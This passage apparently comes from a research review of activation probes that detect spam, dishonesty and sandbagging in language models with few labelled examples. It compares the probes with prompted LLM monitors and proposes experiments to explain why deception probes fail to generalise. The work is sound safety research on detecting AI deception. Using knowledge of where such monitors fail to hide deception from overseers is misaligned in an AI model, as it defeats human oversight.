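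With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, across the five types of probe that did best on each task. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference. This result is useful for rare behaviours because ordinary conversations are easy to collect, but the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples.

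The benefit of extra negatives almost disappeared when the spam probes moved from emails to text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate by about 3 percentage points. A large set of harmless emails can show the probe what normal emails look like, but not normal text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised the AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. A tenfold or twentyfold increase made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated emails. The main results compare probes only with each other, so they don't show whether a language-model monitor given the same few examples would have done better.

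Examples from the setting where the probe will be used are more valuable, though in the high-stakes experiment the synthetic data remained useful even when 256 real examples were available. Further training on just 32 real examples improved the probe, and training on more let it outperform the prompted Llama 3.3 70B monitor. But the researchers didn't train any of the monitors on these examples, so the comparison favours the probe. Chan and colleagues' probes, which beat text monitors at predicting unsafe responses, also had labelled examples from the model they were monitoring.

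### How to separate the explanations

Most deception tests change several things at once. Moving from role-play to sandbagging changes the kind of deception, but also the instructions, the wording and the length of the answers. A better experiment would start from one collection in which the same model gives both honest and deceptive answers to the same prompts, and would change only one aspect at a time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

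| Explanation | Change that should lower the AUROC | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception is several things | A new kind of deception in the same style and format | Examples of the new kind, but not more varied examples of the old one |
| Training picks the wrong direction | New topics and writing styles for the same kind of deception | More varied examples of the old kind |
| The input format changes | Harmless text or extra turns around the same exchange | A different way of combining token scores, or training on the new format |

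Researchers should keep the number of training examples constant, because a more varied set may otherwise help just by being larger. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses in each test, an AUROC of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.04, small enough to detect drops like those in Yoo and Skapars' results. A text classifier trained on the same examples would show whether the changes also affect what a reader can learn from the words.

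The experiment also needs two separate collections of examples for each new kind of deception. Researchers could train a new probe on one collection, using the same components as the original probe, and test it on the other. If the new probe scores well on both, the components contain information about that kind of deception. If it scores well only on the collection it was trained on, it has probably learned a shortcut, and its high score would not be evidence that the original probe had missed anything.
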